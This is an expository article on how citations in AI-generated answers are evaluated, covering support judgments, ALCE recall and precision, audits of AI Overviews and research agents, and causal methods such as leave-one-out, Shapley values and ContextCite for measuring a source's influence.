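A support judgment compares a source with what the answer says, whereas a relevance grade compares the source with the question. The usual standard for support comes from *Measuring Attribution in Natural Language Generation Models* (Rashkin, Nikolaev and colleagues, 2021), which calls a statement "attributable to identified sources", or AIS, if it remains true with "according to this source" in front of it. According to the town's history page (source A), Harnwick Bridge opened in 1932, so that claim is attributable to source A.

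The test is easy to apply to a sentence that makes sense by itself, but many sentences in an answer depend on context. Nobody can check "It took about three years to build" without knowing what "it" is. The AIS definition therefore draws on the linguistic concept of an explicature, the full statement that a sentence makes in its context.

A person or program splits the answer into claims, fills in what each claim leaves implicit, gets the text of the cited source, and judges whether that text supports the claim.

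### Preparing the claims and the text

The simplest way to split an answer is by sentence, as *Enabling Large Language Models to Generate Text with Citations* (Gao, Yen and colleagues, 2023) does. If the answer says "Harnwick Bridge, which has three arches, opened in 1932" and the source gives only the year, this method counts one failure. Splitting the sentence into single facts gives one success for the year and one failure for the arches.

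In *Measuring Google AI Overviews*, Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery (2026) instructed a language model to split the summaries that Google shows above its search results into claims of one fact each, with names in place of pronouns. Two annotators then checked the claims from 100 overviews. Only 24 of the 1,379 claims were faulty, and half of those still depended on something outside the claim. A bigger problem was that the model had skipped 273 facts, about 17% of the total, and nobody knows whether Google's sources supported those facts as often as the rest.

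The checker also needs the source as it stood when the model read it, which providers rarely supply. Xu and colleagues fetched the cited pages themselves, often hours or days later. In their climate category, the pages supported only 48.2% of the claims, mainly because weather sites had since replaced the temperatures and forecasts given in Google's overviews. Those figures may have matched the pages when Google generated the overviews.

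Hirsch, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *Who is the Agent to Blame?*, avoided this problem by running open-source research systems themselves and taking the documents from each run's log. Only people who control the system can do this.

### Citation recall and precision

Gao and colleagues based two scores in their benchmark ALCE (Automatic LLMs' Citation Evaluation) on whether a source supports a claim. They check this with a natural language inference model, which classifies whether one text implies another. Its output, φ(source text, claim), is 1 if the source text implies the claim and 0 if it does not.

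Citation recall concerns the claim. A claim scores 1 if it has at least one citation and its cited sources, joined into a single text, imply it:

φ(all cited sources, claim) = 1

Citation precision concerns each citation. A citation scores 1 if its claim has a recall of 1 and the citation is not "irrelevant", which here means that both of these hold:

φ(this source alone, claim) = 0

φ(the other cited sources, claim) = 1

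In other words, an irrelevant citation doesn't support the claim by itself, and the claim has full support without it.

Suppose a longer answer about Harnwick Bridge makes four claims with five citations. Source A says the bridge opened in May 1932, source B says builders laid the first stone in 1929, and source C is the card club's website.

| Claim | Cited sources | Recall of the claim | Precision of each citation |
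|---|---|---|---|
| Harnwick Bridge opened in 1932 | A and C | 1 | A: 1, C: 0 |
| Harnwick Bridge took about three years to build | A and B | 1 | A: 1, B: 1 |
| Harnwick Bridge has three arches | B | 0 | B: 0 |
| Builders laid the first stone of Harnwick Bridge in 1929 | None | 0 | None |

The recall of the answer is 2/4, or 0.5, and its precision is 3/5, or 0.6. The citation to source C scores 0 because A supports the first claim without it. For the second claim, neither A nor B is enough alone, but together they give both dates, so both citations score 1. Source B supports the last claim, but the claim scores 0 because the answer doesn't cite B for it.

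The precision rule sometimes wrongly marks a source as irrelevant when it supports part of a claim. Suppose one sentence says that builders laid the first stone in 1929 and that the bridge opened in 1932. It cites B, which gives the first date, and A and a tourist guide, which both give the second. If either A or the guide is removed, the remaining sources still cover both facts, so the rule counts each of them as irrelevant and only B scores 1.

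Gao and colleagues acknowledge this flaw. They compared the program's verdicts with human ones and found that about a third of the citations it had marked as irrelevant were fine. The choice of rule can change the score a lot. In *On the Capacity of Citation Generation by Large Language Models* (2024), answers from GPT-3.5 Turbo scored 39.5% under ALCE's precision rule and 72.3% under a revised one.

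ALCE's precision test does not measure influence, even though it removes a source and checks what changes. It removes the source only from the text that the judge sees, after the model has finished writing, so the claim stays the same. Source A therefore scores 1 for the opening year whether the model read the year there or already knew it.

### The audit of Google's AI Overviews

Xu and colleagues at Washington University in St. Louis ran 55,393 searches on trending topics between March 13 and April 21, 2026. Google showed an AI Overview for 7,583 of them, or 13.7%. The researchers could check 7,491 of these overviews, which contained 98,020 claims. A language model, Grok 4.1 Fast Reasoning, compared each claim with the text of all the pages its overview cited and gave the claim one of five labels.

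| Label | Meaning | Example | Share of claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear | A page states the claim | Ryan Coogler won his first Oscar for *Sinners* | 84.6% |
| Vague | The pages support it in broader or less specific terms | The 2026 Oscars should end around 10:30 p.m. | 4.4% |
| Ambiguous | The pages conflict with each other | *Good Grief* is a 2024 film, though one page says 2023 | 1.4% |
| Incorrect | A page contradicts it | Artemis II orbits the Moon, though the pages describe a flyby | 2.7% |
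| Omitted | No page addresses it | Coachella tickets are available on AXS | 7.0% |

The first two labels count as supported, which leaves 11.0% of claims unsupported or in conflict with a source. Only 41.9% of overviews had support for every claim, though the failures were fairly concentrated in some of the overviews. If they had fallen at random, only about 22% of overviews with 13 claims, the average number, would have had none.

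WashU (2026), the university's summary of the study, calls the 11% an upper limit. Some pages had changed, and the researchers did not collect posts from sites such as Reddit and YouTube. About 60% of the claims labeled incorrect or omitted came from overviews that cited at least one such site. If the posts supported all of these claims, the rate would fall to about 5.3%.

There is weaker evidence that the true rate is no higher. Human annotators agreed with 98 of 100 of the model's labels, and both of the labels they disagreed with were too generous. But they checked only 20 claims for each label, including Clear, which covers most of the data. One error in 20 is compatible with a true error rate from below 1% to about 25%. The annotators also worked from the references the model had matched to each claim, so they could have missed relevant text in other pages.

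A claim may be true even if its source doesn't support it. Search Engine Roundtable's *New Study Points to Holes In AI Overviews* (2026) relays a *New York Times* report on a separate study by the company Oumi. The Oumi study rated 91% of AI Overviews accurate after Google moved to Gemini 3, but more than half of those were "ungrounded".

### Working links and weaker support in research reports

Support is much less common in the reports of deep research agents, which run many searches and write long answers. In *Cited but Not Verified*, Onweller, Lumer and colleagues (2026) used 130 research questions to test 14 models. For each pair of a sentence and a cited page, they checked whether the link worked, whether the page was on the same topic as the sentence, and whether it supported the facts in the sentence. A language model judged the last two. The support check was strict, since a pair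 failed if the page contradicted the facts or left them out, or if the judge was uncertain.

For each of the eleven models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, at least 94% of links worked and at least 80% of pages were on topic. The share of pairs that passed the support check ranged from 38.9% for GPT-5 Mini to 76.8% for Claude Opus 4.5. GPT-5.4 had no dead links in the rounded results and 93.7% of its pages were on topic, but only 47.7% of its pairs passed. These models' newer successors may do better.

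Onweller and colleagues also varied the number of tool calls, such as searches, that two of the models could make. The table gives the percentage of pairs that passed the support check.

| Maximum tool calls | GPT-5.4 | Claude Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 78.6% | 80.0% |
| 10 | 45.9% | 74.4% |
| 50 | 38.0% | 61.2% |
| 100 | 37.2% | 58.7% |
| 150 | 16.7% | 57.9% |

The average fall is 42 percentage points. The shares of working links and on-topic pages stayed above 92% at every level, so a reader who only clicked the links and skimmed the pages would not notice the decline. Onweller and colleagues think the models become overloaded and lose track of which fact came from which page. That is plausible, but how they judged citations may account for some of the fall.

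### Should sources be judged together or one by one?

The audit of AI Overviews judged each claim against all the pages cited anywhere in the overview. ALCE joins only the sources cited for that claim, and *Cited but Not Verified* judges every cited page separately. These choices make a big difference, even for the short answer about Harnwick Bridge:

| Method | What passes | Score |
|---|---|---|
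| Every source in the answer, judged together | 3 of 4 claims | 75% |
| Only the sources cited for the claim, judged together | 2 of 4 claims | 50% |
| Each cited source, judged separately | 1 of 5 pairs | 20% |

The first method accepts the uncited claim about 1929 because the answer cites source B elsewhere. The last method rejects both citations for the claim that building took three years, because source A gives only the end date and source B only the start date.

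Judging sources separately is useful when a reader is likely to click a single link, because it measures how often that link will be enough. To find out whether the cited evidence as a whole backs the answer, a checker has to read the sources together. The studies used different questions and methods, so the 89% support rate for AI Overviews and the 39% to 77% rates for research reports can't show that Google's summaries are more reliable.

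Judging pages separately could also exaggerate the effect of deeper search. With more pages, a model may combine facts from several of them in one sentence and cite them all. Each citation then fails, even if the pages together support the sentence. Onweller and colleagues also apply a citation to any uncited sentences before it in the same passage, which could create more failures if the model meant the citation only for the last sentence. Judging the same reports with the cited pages taken separately and then together would show how much of the decline remains.

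### Claims that need inference

Even with all the right sources, the judge has to decide how much a reader may infer. No page in the audit gave an end time for the 2026 Oscars. One gave 10:30 p.m. for the 2025 ceremony, another gave the show's usual length as about three and a half hours, and the judge passed the overview's claim about 2026 as Vague. A stricter judge could reasonably have failed it. The claim that Harnwick Bridge took about three years to build requires a smaller inference, since the judge must subtract the dates and treat the first stone as the start of the work.

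*Citation Failure in LLMs* (Buchmann and Gurevych, 2025) gives an example that needs two sources. The question is when a coup took place in the capital of the Democratic Republic of the Congo. One document says that Kinshasa is the capital, and another reports a coup in Kinshasa on March 28, 2004. The second document gives the date but doesn't show that Kinshasa is the capital.

Buchmann and Gurevych cite earlier research in which the accuracy of automatic judges fell to about 50% in complex cases. That is no better than chance for a yes-or-no judgment when half the claims are supported and half are not. They avoided the problem by using questions whose correct answers and necessary documents were already known.

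Models also have trouble citing this kind of evidence. When the open model Qwen3-32B answered correctly, it cited 99.8% of the necessary evidence on a set of questions that needed one document, but 73.8% on a set that needed two to four. Models tended to cite the document that contained the final answer and miss the earlier ones. A support check will then fail a correct claim, even though the model had enough evidence in its context. Buchmann and Gurevych call this citation failure and distinguish it from response failure, where no combination of the sources supports the answer. A developer can fix a citation failure by adding a citation, but has to change the answer to fix a response failure.

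### How closely do model judges agree with people?

How closely a model judge agrees with people depends on what it has to decide. In the ALCE study, Cohen's kappa between the inference model and human annotators was 0.70 for recall and 0.53 for precision. Precision is harder to judge because it depends on partial support, which the inference model cannot detect. The average scores were still close. On one dataset, recall for ChatGPT's answers was 74.7% when judged by people and 75.3% when judged by the model. As with relevance, a model judge can be good enough to compare systems while making many mistakes on single claims.

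Hirsch and colleagues asked for a more detailed verdict, with six possible labels for what, if anything, was wrong with a sentence. On 50 sentences, their method matched the final human label 76% of the time, with a kappa of 0.62. The annotators' kappa with one another was 0.71, so some sentences were hard for people too.

### Tracing an error to one agent

That detailed verdict was part of an attempt to find where support gets lost. In the research systems that Hirsch and colleagues studied, one agent searches and summarizes pages, another writes notes with citations, and a third, the orchestrator, puts the final report together. A fact or its citation can go wrong when one agent hands its work to the next.

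For each badly cited sentence in the report, the method starts with the agent that wrote it and compares the sentence with that agent's own inputs. There are four kinds of error:

- Hallucination: the inputs don't fully support the sentence.
- Uncited input reliance: the inputs support it, but only with the help of text that had no citation.
- Uncited output: cited inputs support it, but the agent left out the citations.
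- Insufficient citations: the agent kept some of the necessary citations and dropped others.

Suppose the notes on Harnwick Bridge cite source A for its completion in 1932 and source B for the start of construction in 1929. If the orchestrator writes that the bridge took three years to build and cites only A, the error is insufficient citations. If an agent has made no error, the method moves back to the agent that wrote the supporting text and repeats the test.

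Here are the results for three systems on 20 research tasks:

| System | Citation recall of the reports | Errors traced to the orchestrator | Errors that were hallucinations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia AI-Q | 58.7% | 84.7% | About 31% |
| MS-Agent | 28.5% | 52.6% | About 11% |
| TrajectoryKit | 7.1% | 100% | 95% |

TrajectoryKit, which runs on a much smaller model than the other systems' orchestrators, often cited real sources for invented statistics. Some of MS-Agent's reports cited the system's internal notes instead of web pages, which is much easier to fix.

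The method probably attributes too many errors to the orchestrator. It checks the orchestrator first and stops when it finds an error, so if the note-writing agent invented a fact and the orchestrator then dropped its citation, the method records only the orchestrator's error. A separate test sampled sentences from each of AI-Q's agents and found mistakes in 70.8% of the note-writing agent's sentences and 30.9% of the orchestrator's.

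Hirsch and colleagues tried two changes to AI-Q on 50 tasks. Telling the orchestrator not to use uncited information raised citation recall from 64.5% to 69.6%, and replacing the notes with extracts from the pages raised it to 69.7%. These figures have standard errors of three to four points, so the improvement is promising but uncertain.

Because the tracing method only compares texts, it can't tell whether the orchestrator relied on a note that supports its sentence.

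### Why support does not depend on the model

The judge's verdict, φ(source text, claim), depends only on the source text and the claim, so source A supports the year 1932 whichever model makes the claim. A model's overall support rate does depend on the model, because different models make different claims and choose different sources.

In one ALCE experiment, passages supported statements that they could not have influenced through the model's context. Gao and colleagues had ChatGPT answer questions with no passages in its context, then used a program to attach the best match from 100 retrieved passages to each statement. On one dataset, the attached passage fully supported 26.7% of the statements, compared with 73.6% when the model was given passages and cited them itself. ALCE still gave the supported statements full marks for citation recall.

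## Why can logs and annotations not show that a source influenced the answer?

To find out whether a source influenced an answer, one has to compare what the model does with the source and what it would do without it. For source A, the town's history page, and the claim that Harnwick Bridge opened in 1932, the comparison is a difference between two probabilities:

influence = P(claim, with A in the context) − P(claim, with A left out)

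The model, the question, the instructions and the other sources are the same with and without the source being tested. Its influence can be negative. If a model gives the right year with probability 0.95 without the card club's page in the context and 0.80 with it, the page has an influence of −0.15.

A log records a run with A in the context, and annotators judge the texts from that run. Neither gives the probability with A left out.

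### Two models with the same transcript

Suppose two models answer the Harnwick question. The informed model was trained on the town's history and the uninformed model wasn't. The probabilities here are invented.

| | Informed model | Uninformed model |
|---|---|---|
| Search trace | Returned A, B and C | Returned A, B and C |
| Answer | 1932, citing A | 1932, citing A |
| Relevance grade of A | 3 | 3 |
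| Does A support the claim? | Yes | Yes |
| Probability of the claim with A | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| Probability of the claim without A | 0.94 | 0.03 |
| Influence of A | 0.01 | 0.92 |

The two runs differ only in the last two rows, which no log contains. Even a log that recorded the model's probability for each word would show 0.95 in both cases. Any method that uses only the transcript therefore gives the same result for both models, and that result is wrong for at least one of them. If the result is a numerical estimate of influence, the one with the smallest worst-case error is 0.465, halfway between the true values, and it is off by 0.455 for each model. Knowing which model wrote the answer helps only if someone already has evidence of what that model does without the source.

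*Certifying Interventional Agreement Among Observationally Equivalent Causal Models* (Khanzadeh, Platnick and colleagues, 2026) proves a general result of this kind for systems of yes-or-no variables. Suppose several explanations fit all the observations but predict different results if someone changed the system. Then no method that learns only from observations can guarantee an error rate below half of the largest difference between those predictions. More observations don't help if they never include the situations that would distinguish the explanations.

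They also trained image-recognition networks on 60,000 pictures of handwritten digits in which the color of the ink tracked the size of the digit. The networks made no errors on new pictures of the same kind. But when the researchers edited individual digits, the networks' answers differed from labels based on shape on 26% of the edits, and labels based on color differed from those shape labels equally often. Color and shape had pointed to the same answer in the original pictures, just as memory and source A both point to 1932.

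### Would a larger log help?

We can't simply take the missing probability from other runs, where the system did not search or the search did not return the source, because those runs differ in other ways as well. *Theoretical Impediments to Machine Learning With Seven Sparks from the Causal Revolution* (Pearl, 2018) describes this as the difference between seeing and doing. P(y | x) is the probability of y in cases where we see x, while P(y | do(x)) is the probability of y if we make x happen, which is called an intervention. Influence is a difference between two probabilities of the second kind.

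Suppose a log covers 2,000 questions, half about established facts and half about recent events. The system searches mostly for the questions about recent events, because the model can answer most of the others without searching.

| Questions | Correct with a search | Correct without a search |
|---|---|---|
| Established facts | 95 of 100 (95%) | 846 of 900 (94%) |
| Recent events | 720 of 900 (80%) | 5 of 100 (5%) |
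| All | 815 of 1,000 (81.5%) | 851 of 1,000 (85.1%) |

In the totals, searching appears to lower accuracy by 3.6 percentage points. Within each group it raises accuracy, by 1 point for established facts and 75 for recent events. The groups are equally large, so the average effect is 38 points. Weighting the groups this way is a standard method for estimating the effect of an intervention without performing one:

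P(y | do(x)) = Σ P(y | x, z) × P(z), where z is the kind of question

The formula is correct only if nothing besides the kind of question affects both whether the system searches and whether the answer is right. If the system also tends to search more often when a question about recent events is harder, the estimate of 75 points is too low. Pearl points out that in a case with this structure, the data can neither confirm nor refute the assumption that nothing else affects both. The method also needs runs without the source for each kind of question, so it can't be used on a log in which every Harnwick run returned source A.

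Real logs have the same problem. In *Retrieved but Not Read*, for example, the models chose which pages to open, so the higher rate of out-of-date answers from snippets could have other causes. The paper then gave models the evidence directly, an intervention that tested whether access to it would have prevented the errors.

The larger models that Abbas and colleagues tested cited about as often when answering from memory as when answering from the passages. For Llama-3.1-8B, claims taken from the passages outnumbered claims from memory by 5.3 to 1 among all claims, and by 5.5 to 1 among those with a citation. Because these ratios are so close, a citation is almost no evidence that this model took a claim from the passages rather than from memory.

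In that experiment, answers the model gave from memory would have failed a support check, because the researchers had put false values in the passages. But in an ordinary run, where the passages agree with the model's memory, the same citations would pass the check.

### What makes a citation faithful?

In a preprint, Wallat and colleagues define a faithful citation as one whose retrieved source supports the statement and had a causal effect on it. The published version, *Correctness is not Faithfulness in Retrieval Augmented Generation Attributions* (2025), applies both conditions to the underlying claim instead. The published wording is better because the statement is only the words that carry the citation, which can be very short. In an answer about penguins, a citation follows the word "tallest", but the underlying claim is that the emperor penguin is the tallest penguin in the world.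 A document could lead a model to write "tallest" without supporting that claim.

In one version of their Berlin example, the model cites document 1, which says that Berlin is the capital, and document 2, which says that Berlin has the best nightlife. An annotator checking for support would reject the citation of document 2 but accept the citation of document 1, even if the model answered from memory.

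The definition sets no minimum size for the causal effect. Under a literal reading, the informed model's citation of source A is faithful, because A raised the probability of 1932 by 0.01. Anyone who uses the definition to score citations has to choose a threshold.

A model can also use a source without depending on it. A model that can name the capital of Germany from memory might still copy "Berlin" from document 1 when the document is there. If the document were removed, the model would give the same answer from memory, so the document's measured influence would be close to zero. Wallat and colleagues want a faithful citation to reflect a flow of information from document to claim, which the difference in probability can miss. A small influence therefore shows that the claim didn't depend on the source, but the model may still have used it.

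Wallat and colleagues acknowledge that their definition is abstract and offer two more concrete conditions that a faithful citation must meet. First, if someone changes the relevant information in the cited source, the model should either make a different statement or reach the same statement in a different way, for example from memory or another source. Second, adding irrelevant documents should not change the citation as long as the answer stays the same.

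The condition about altered information is hard to test. Suppose someone changes 1932 to 1935 in source A and the model still answers 1932. The model may never have used A, or it may have used A originally and switched to memory after the edit. The condition allows that switch, so the unchanged answer doesn't prove the original citation unfaithful. Wallat and colleagues thought that telling these cases apart would require a better understanding of the model's internal process than current techniques allow. They therefore tested only the condition about irrelevant documents, by planting words from the answer in other documents. A model can pass that test and still be unfaithful, because the informed model might keep citing source A however many irrelevant pages someone adds.

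*How Do LLMs Cite?* goes further, arguing that nobody can assess faithfulness from a model's inputs and outputs, so researchers must look inside it. That seems right for a model that could either copy "Berlin" or recall it. But it is too strong as a general rule, because researchers can tell the informed and uninformed models apart just by removing source A and running each model several times.

Whether influence matters depends on what a citation is for. Wallat and colleagues think a claim from memory should have no citation, or should name "model memory" as its source. A reader who only wants to check that Berlin is the capital would be worse off without the citation to document 1, which is useful for that however the model got its answer. The origin of an answer matters more when someone has to explain a decision. *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026), a thesis on the limits of AI systems,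 gives the example of a compliance assistant whose users need to know which passage of a regulation caused a ruling.

### What a claim of influence has to specify

The statement "source A influenced the answer" is incomplete until one says which part of the output it refers to. Here are some more invented probabilities for the informed model:

| Part of the output | Without A | With A | Influence of A |
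|---|---|---|---|
| The claim that the bridge opened in 1932 | 0.94 | 0.95 | 0.01 |
| The wording "opened to traffic in May 1932" | 0.05 | 0.60 | 0.55 |
| A citation of A | 0.00 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Another search to confirm the year | 0.70 | 0.10 | −0.60 |

Someone could use this table to argue either that A had almost no influence or that it had a great deal. The effect on the citation is the least informative, because a model can hardly cite a page it never received. The model may also produce the citation separately from the claim. *How Do LLMs Cite?* found signs of this in an 8-billion-parameter model, whose citations seemed to depend largely on a check for whether the question and the document named the same thing. The study did not trace how the model produced the answer, however.

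The distinction between claims and wording also matters in research on training data. Worledge and colleagues note that existing methods measure how much a training source changes the model's loss, which is higher for text to which the model assigns a lower probability. The loss can change a lot when only the wording becomes less likely and the meaning stays the same. They therefore recommend also developing methods that compare meanings.

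A researcher also has to specify the comparison, because removing a source, replacing it with another, and altering what it says can give different results for the same answer. If the context also contains a tourist guide that gives the year, removing source A may have no effect even on the uninformed model, while removing both would have a large effect. Replacing a source keeps the amount of text about the same. *How Do LLMs Cite?* replaced each supporting document with an unrelated one that had a similar sentence structure. Altering the year in A tests whether the answer follows the page's content, not just whether the page's presence makes a difference.

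Whether the claim concerns one answer or an average also matters. If the uninformed model answers 100 times with source A, about 95 of the answers give 1932. Without A, only about three would, so at most three of the 95 would have given 1932 anyway. For the informed model, at least 89 of its 95 answers giving 1932 would have done so without A. A was therefore very likely necessary for any given 1932 answer from the uninformed model, but these figures can't show which answers, if any, were exceptions.

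Averages over many questions can hide even more. A model might already know the answers to three quarters of its questions and have to look up the rest. With the influences from the Harnwick example, its sources would then have an average influence of about 0.24, which is far from the actual influence on any single question.

Finally, a source can influence an answer through the context or through training. Suppose the only difference between the informed and uninformed models is that the informed one was trained on the history page. Without the page in the context, the informed model answers 1932 with probability 0.94 and the uninformed model with probability 0.03, so training on the page raised the probability by 0.91. Removing the page from the informed model's context measures only the page's influence through the context, which is 0.01. Measuring the 0.91 requires a comparison with a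 model trained without the page, which Worledge and colleagues describe.

### When is a match strong evidence by itself?

Sometimes there is no need to run the model without the source, because it almost certainly would not have made the same claim. Suppose a town reports this morning that 48,217 people crossed Harnwick Bridge on the day it reopened, and a model then gives this number and cites the report. Even if the model knew that the count had five digits, it would have had roughly a 1 in 90,000 chance of guessing it. The probability of the claim without the report is practically zero, so almost all of its probability with the report is due to the report.

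This is a good argument, and it can make an experiment unnecessary. It works because assumptions about the world supply the probability that the log lacks. They have to exclude every other way in which the model could have produced the number:

- **Training.** The model must not have learned the number earlier. A recent publication date usually rules this out, but providers update their models, and some facts are public before the event. A page about yesterday's opening ceremony may give a date that the town announced a year ago.
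- **Other text in the context.** The number must not appear in another page, a snippet, the user's question or an earlier message. If a newspaper article in the context also gives it, the match shows that at least one of the two sources had an influence, but not which. Checking this requires the full context, which providers don't normally supply.
- **Inference.** The model must not be able to work the number out. A model that reads that work on a bridge began in 1929 and took three years can give 1932 without any page that states it.
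- **Chance.** The number has to be hard to guess, and the investigator must not have picked it from a large set of comparisons. Someone who compares hundreds of years in answers with hundreds of web pages will find many matches that mean nothing.
- **Order of events.** The text must have reached the context before the model wrote the claim. A page whose author copied the number from the model's answer would match just as well.

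The year 1932 fails several of these tests because it is an old fact that may be in the training data, other pages may give it, and a model has a fair chance of guessing it. A distinctive mistake is better evidence than a correct date. If the history page misspells the name of the bridge's engineer in an unusual way and the answer repeats the misspelling, the match is hard to explain unless the misspelling came from that page or a copy of it.

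Even a convincing match shows influence only on the detail that matches. The crossing count may come from the town's report while the rest of the answer comes from memory. The absence of a distinctive match also isn't evidence that a source had no influence. The uninformed model depends on source A for the year, but a well-informed model could have written the copied text without that source.

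## What does removing a source from the context measure?

A log doesn't record how probable the answer would have been without the source. The most direct way to measure this is to delete the source, keep everything else in the context, and run the model again. The basic version, leave-one-out, does this for each source in turn.

### Leave-one-out, step by step

Liu, Kandpal and Raffel (2024), in *AttriBoT*, define the score of a source as a difference between two log-probabilities:

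score = log P(answer | question, all sources) − log P(answer | question, all sources except this one)

For the Harnwick answer, the steps are:

1. Save the exact context and the answer.
2. Compute the log-probability of the answer with the full context, by adding up the log-probabilities of its tokens.
3. Delete source A and compute the log-probability of the same answer again.
4. Subtract the second number from the first.
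5. Put A back, and do the same for B and then C.

Three sources take four computations, and n sources take n + 1. Here are some invented results for the uninformed model, which had never seen anything about Harnwick in training:

| Source removed | Probability of the answer | Score |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.95 | |
| A, the history page | 0.03 | 3.46 |
| B, the report on repairs | 0.94 | 0.01 |
| C, the card club's page | 0.97 | −0.02 |

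With natural logarithms, a score of 0.69 means removing the source halves the probability, and 3.46 means removing it divides the probability by about 32. The card club's score is negative because the answer becomes slightly more likely without the club's page. The score depends only on the ratio of the two probabilities, so a fall from 0.95 to 0.475 gets the same score as a fall from 0.002 to 0.001, though no reader would notice the second. It therefore helps to report the probabilities as well.

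The result also depends on how much text counts as one source. If the history page gives the year in its first paragraph and again in a caption, deleting just one of the two may have almost no effect, even though deleting the whole page has a large one.

Deleting a sentence can also change the meaning of those that remain. Cohen-Wang and colleagues give the example of a text that says John lives in Boston, Charlie lives in New York, and "he" sometimes visits San Francisco. If the sentence about Charlie is deleted, "he" refers to John instead of Charlie.

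### Scoring the old answer or generating a new one

This form of leave-one-out computes how likely the model would have been to write its original answer if the source had not been in the context. The alternative is to have the model generate a new answer without the source. The two methods can disagree for good reasons.

The informed model already knew the year but picked up the phrase "opened to traffic in May 1932" from source A. In the earlier example, the probability of that wording was 0.60 with A and 0.05 without it, so re-scoring the wording gives A a score of 2.48. If the model instead writes 100 new answers with A and 100 without it, about 95 of those written with A and 94 of those written without it give 1932. The first result is the relevant one for tracing where the sentence came from, and the second for tracing where the year came from.

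Re-scoring part of an answer can also underrate a source, because the earlier part of the answer stays in the context. Cohen-Wang and colleagues describe a response that says a man was born in 1990 and then that he is 34 years old. When they score the second sentence, the model still has the first, so it can work out the age even after the source with the birth year is removed. The source gets a low score for the age, although the age came from it indirectly. Generating a new answer would avoid this problem, since the model would have to find the birth year again. *Tokengeist* (Tang, Barke and Agarwal, 2026) reports the same problem on a larger scale in long runs, where scoring only the last step misses sources whose content the model had restated earlier.

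Generating a new answer also shows what would have replaced the old one. Without source A, the output might be "1930", "I don't know", or a request for another search. Re-scoring doesn't show which of these would occur.

Re-scoring takes much less work, however. The model can process a finished answer in one pass. Generating a new answer takes one step per token and has to be repeated many times, and someone must then judge whether each version makes the same claim. The main obstacle to re-scoring is that it requires the model's log-probabilities for a given text. Some providers return only text, so their models need a different kind of score.

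### How much of the change is noise?

A model usually picks each token at random according to its probabilities, so two runs on the same context can give different answers. An investigator has to know how much answers vary between such runs before attributing a change in the answer to the removal of a source.

Suppose 19 of 20 answers give 1932 with source A in the context, and 17 of 20 give it without A, a difference of 10 percentage points. The investigator then runs the model 20 more times with A in the context, and 17 answers give 1932. The two batches with the same context differed by as much as the batches with and without A, so the experiment hasn't shown that A influenced the answer.

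One can also calculate the expected variation. If the true probability is p in both batches and each has n runs, the standard error of the difference is

√(2p(1 − p) / n)

For p = 0.9 and n = 20, the standard error of the difference is about 0.095, so a gap of 10 percentage points could easily arise by chance. Measuring an influence of 0.02 when p is around 0.94 calls for a standard error of 0.01 or less, which takes about 1,100 runs with the source and as many without it.

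The formula assumes that chance in picking tokens is the only thing that varies. Repeating unchanged runs is a better check because it also picks up variation nobody thought of. A few precautions make it more reliable:

- Save the context and reuse it. If the system searches again each time, it may return different pages.
- Alternate the changed and unchanged runs. If all the unchanged runs come first and the provider updates the model halfway through, the update will look like an effect of the source.
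- Allow for the number of sources. With a threshold that noise exceeds 5% of the time, a test of 40 irrelevant sources will flag about two of them.
- Delete something harmless. Any deletion shortens the context and moves later text forward. Removing an irrelevant page of similar length shows how much that matters.

Making the model always choose its most likely token removes most of the randomness, but it also hides any influence too small to change which answer is most likely.

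Re-scoring is less noisy because it involves no random choice of tokens, but it isn't perfectly repeatable. Liu and colleagues computed the same scores in two ways that should have given identical results and found small differences, which they attributed to rounding errors. Re-scoring the unchanged context a few times shows how large such errors are on a given system.

### When two sources give the same year

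Leave-one-out has a more serious weakness than noise. Suppose the context contains the history page and a tourist guide, and both say that Harnwick Bridge opened in 1932. The model can otherwise only guess, and its probability of answering 1932 is as follows:

| Sources in the context | Probability of 1932 |
|---|---|
| History page and guide | 0.95 |
| History page only | 0.94 |
| Guide only | 0.93 |
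| Neither | 0.10 |

Removing the history page lowers the probability from 0.95 to 0.93, so its leave-one-out score is 0.02 (using probabilities, not logarithms, to keep the sums simple). The guide's score is 0.01. Together the two sources raise the probability by 0.85, but someone reading only the leave-one-out scores would conclude that neither mattered.

Shapley values, which come from game theory, handle this case differently. They imagine adding the sources to an empty context one at a time, and give each source its average contribution over all possible orders. With two sources there are two orders:

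- History page first: it raises the probability from 0.10 to 0.94, a gain of 0.84. The guide then adds 0.01.
- Guide first: it raises the probability from 0.10 to 0.93, a gain of 0.83. The history page then adds 0.02.

The Shapley value of the history page is (0.84 + 0.02) / 2 = 0.43, and the guide's is (0.83 + 0.01) / 2 = 0.42. They add up to 0.85, the whole effect of having both sources.

Both calculations are correct, but they measure different things. Leave-one-out measures how the answer would change if one page were removed and all the others stayed. The town's webmaster needs to know this before taking the history page down, and in this case the model would still answer 1932. Shapley values divide the credit for the answer among the sources. They are the better choice if, for instance, a company wants to pay the publishers whose pages its answers rely on, since payments based on leave-one-out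 would give these two publishers almost nothing for an answer that depends on their pages.

Shapley values can be the same whether or not losing one source would matter. Suppose two other sources each supply a different part of the evidence, and the probability is 0.10 with neither, 0.53 with only the first, 0.52 with only the second and 0.95 with both. Their Shapley values are 0.43 and 0.42, the same as in the Harnwick case. Only the leave-one-out scores distinguish the two cases. They are 0.43 and 0.42 here, but 0.02 and 0.01 in the Harnwick case, where removing either source barely changes the probability. It is therefore worth computing both measures or reporting the four probabilities.

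Calculating exact Shapley values is easy with two sources, but the number of combinations doubles with each additional source. Ten sources have 1,024 combinations and twenty have more than a million, so people usually estimate the values from a sample of combinations.

### ContextCite

Cohen-Wang and colleagues also work from a sample of combinations. Their method, ContextCite, normally treats each sentence in the context as a source:

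1. Flip a coin for each sentence, and delete those that come up tails.
2. Compute the probability p of the original statement given the sentences that remain.
3. Repeat with new coin flips, for example 32 times in all.
4. Fit a formula that predicts the probability from the list of sentences present.

The formula is linear:

log(p / (1 − p)) ≈ b + w₁v₁ + w₂v₂ + …

Here vᵢ is 1 if sentence i was present and 0 if it wasn't, and the weight wᵢ is that sentence's score. The formula predicts log(p / (1 − p)) instead of p because a sum of weights can be any number, while a probability must be between 0 and 1.

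Cohen-Wang and colleagues fit the weights with LASSO, a kind of regression that sets most small weights to exactly zero. This is why 32 runs can be enough for a much longer list of sentences, as long as only a few of the sentences matter. In one example, Llama-3-8B answered a question about the weather in Antarctica from a context of 98 sentences, two of which were responsible for most of the effect.

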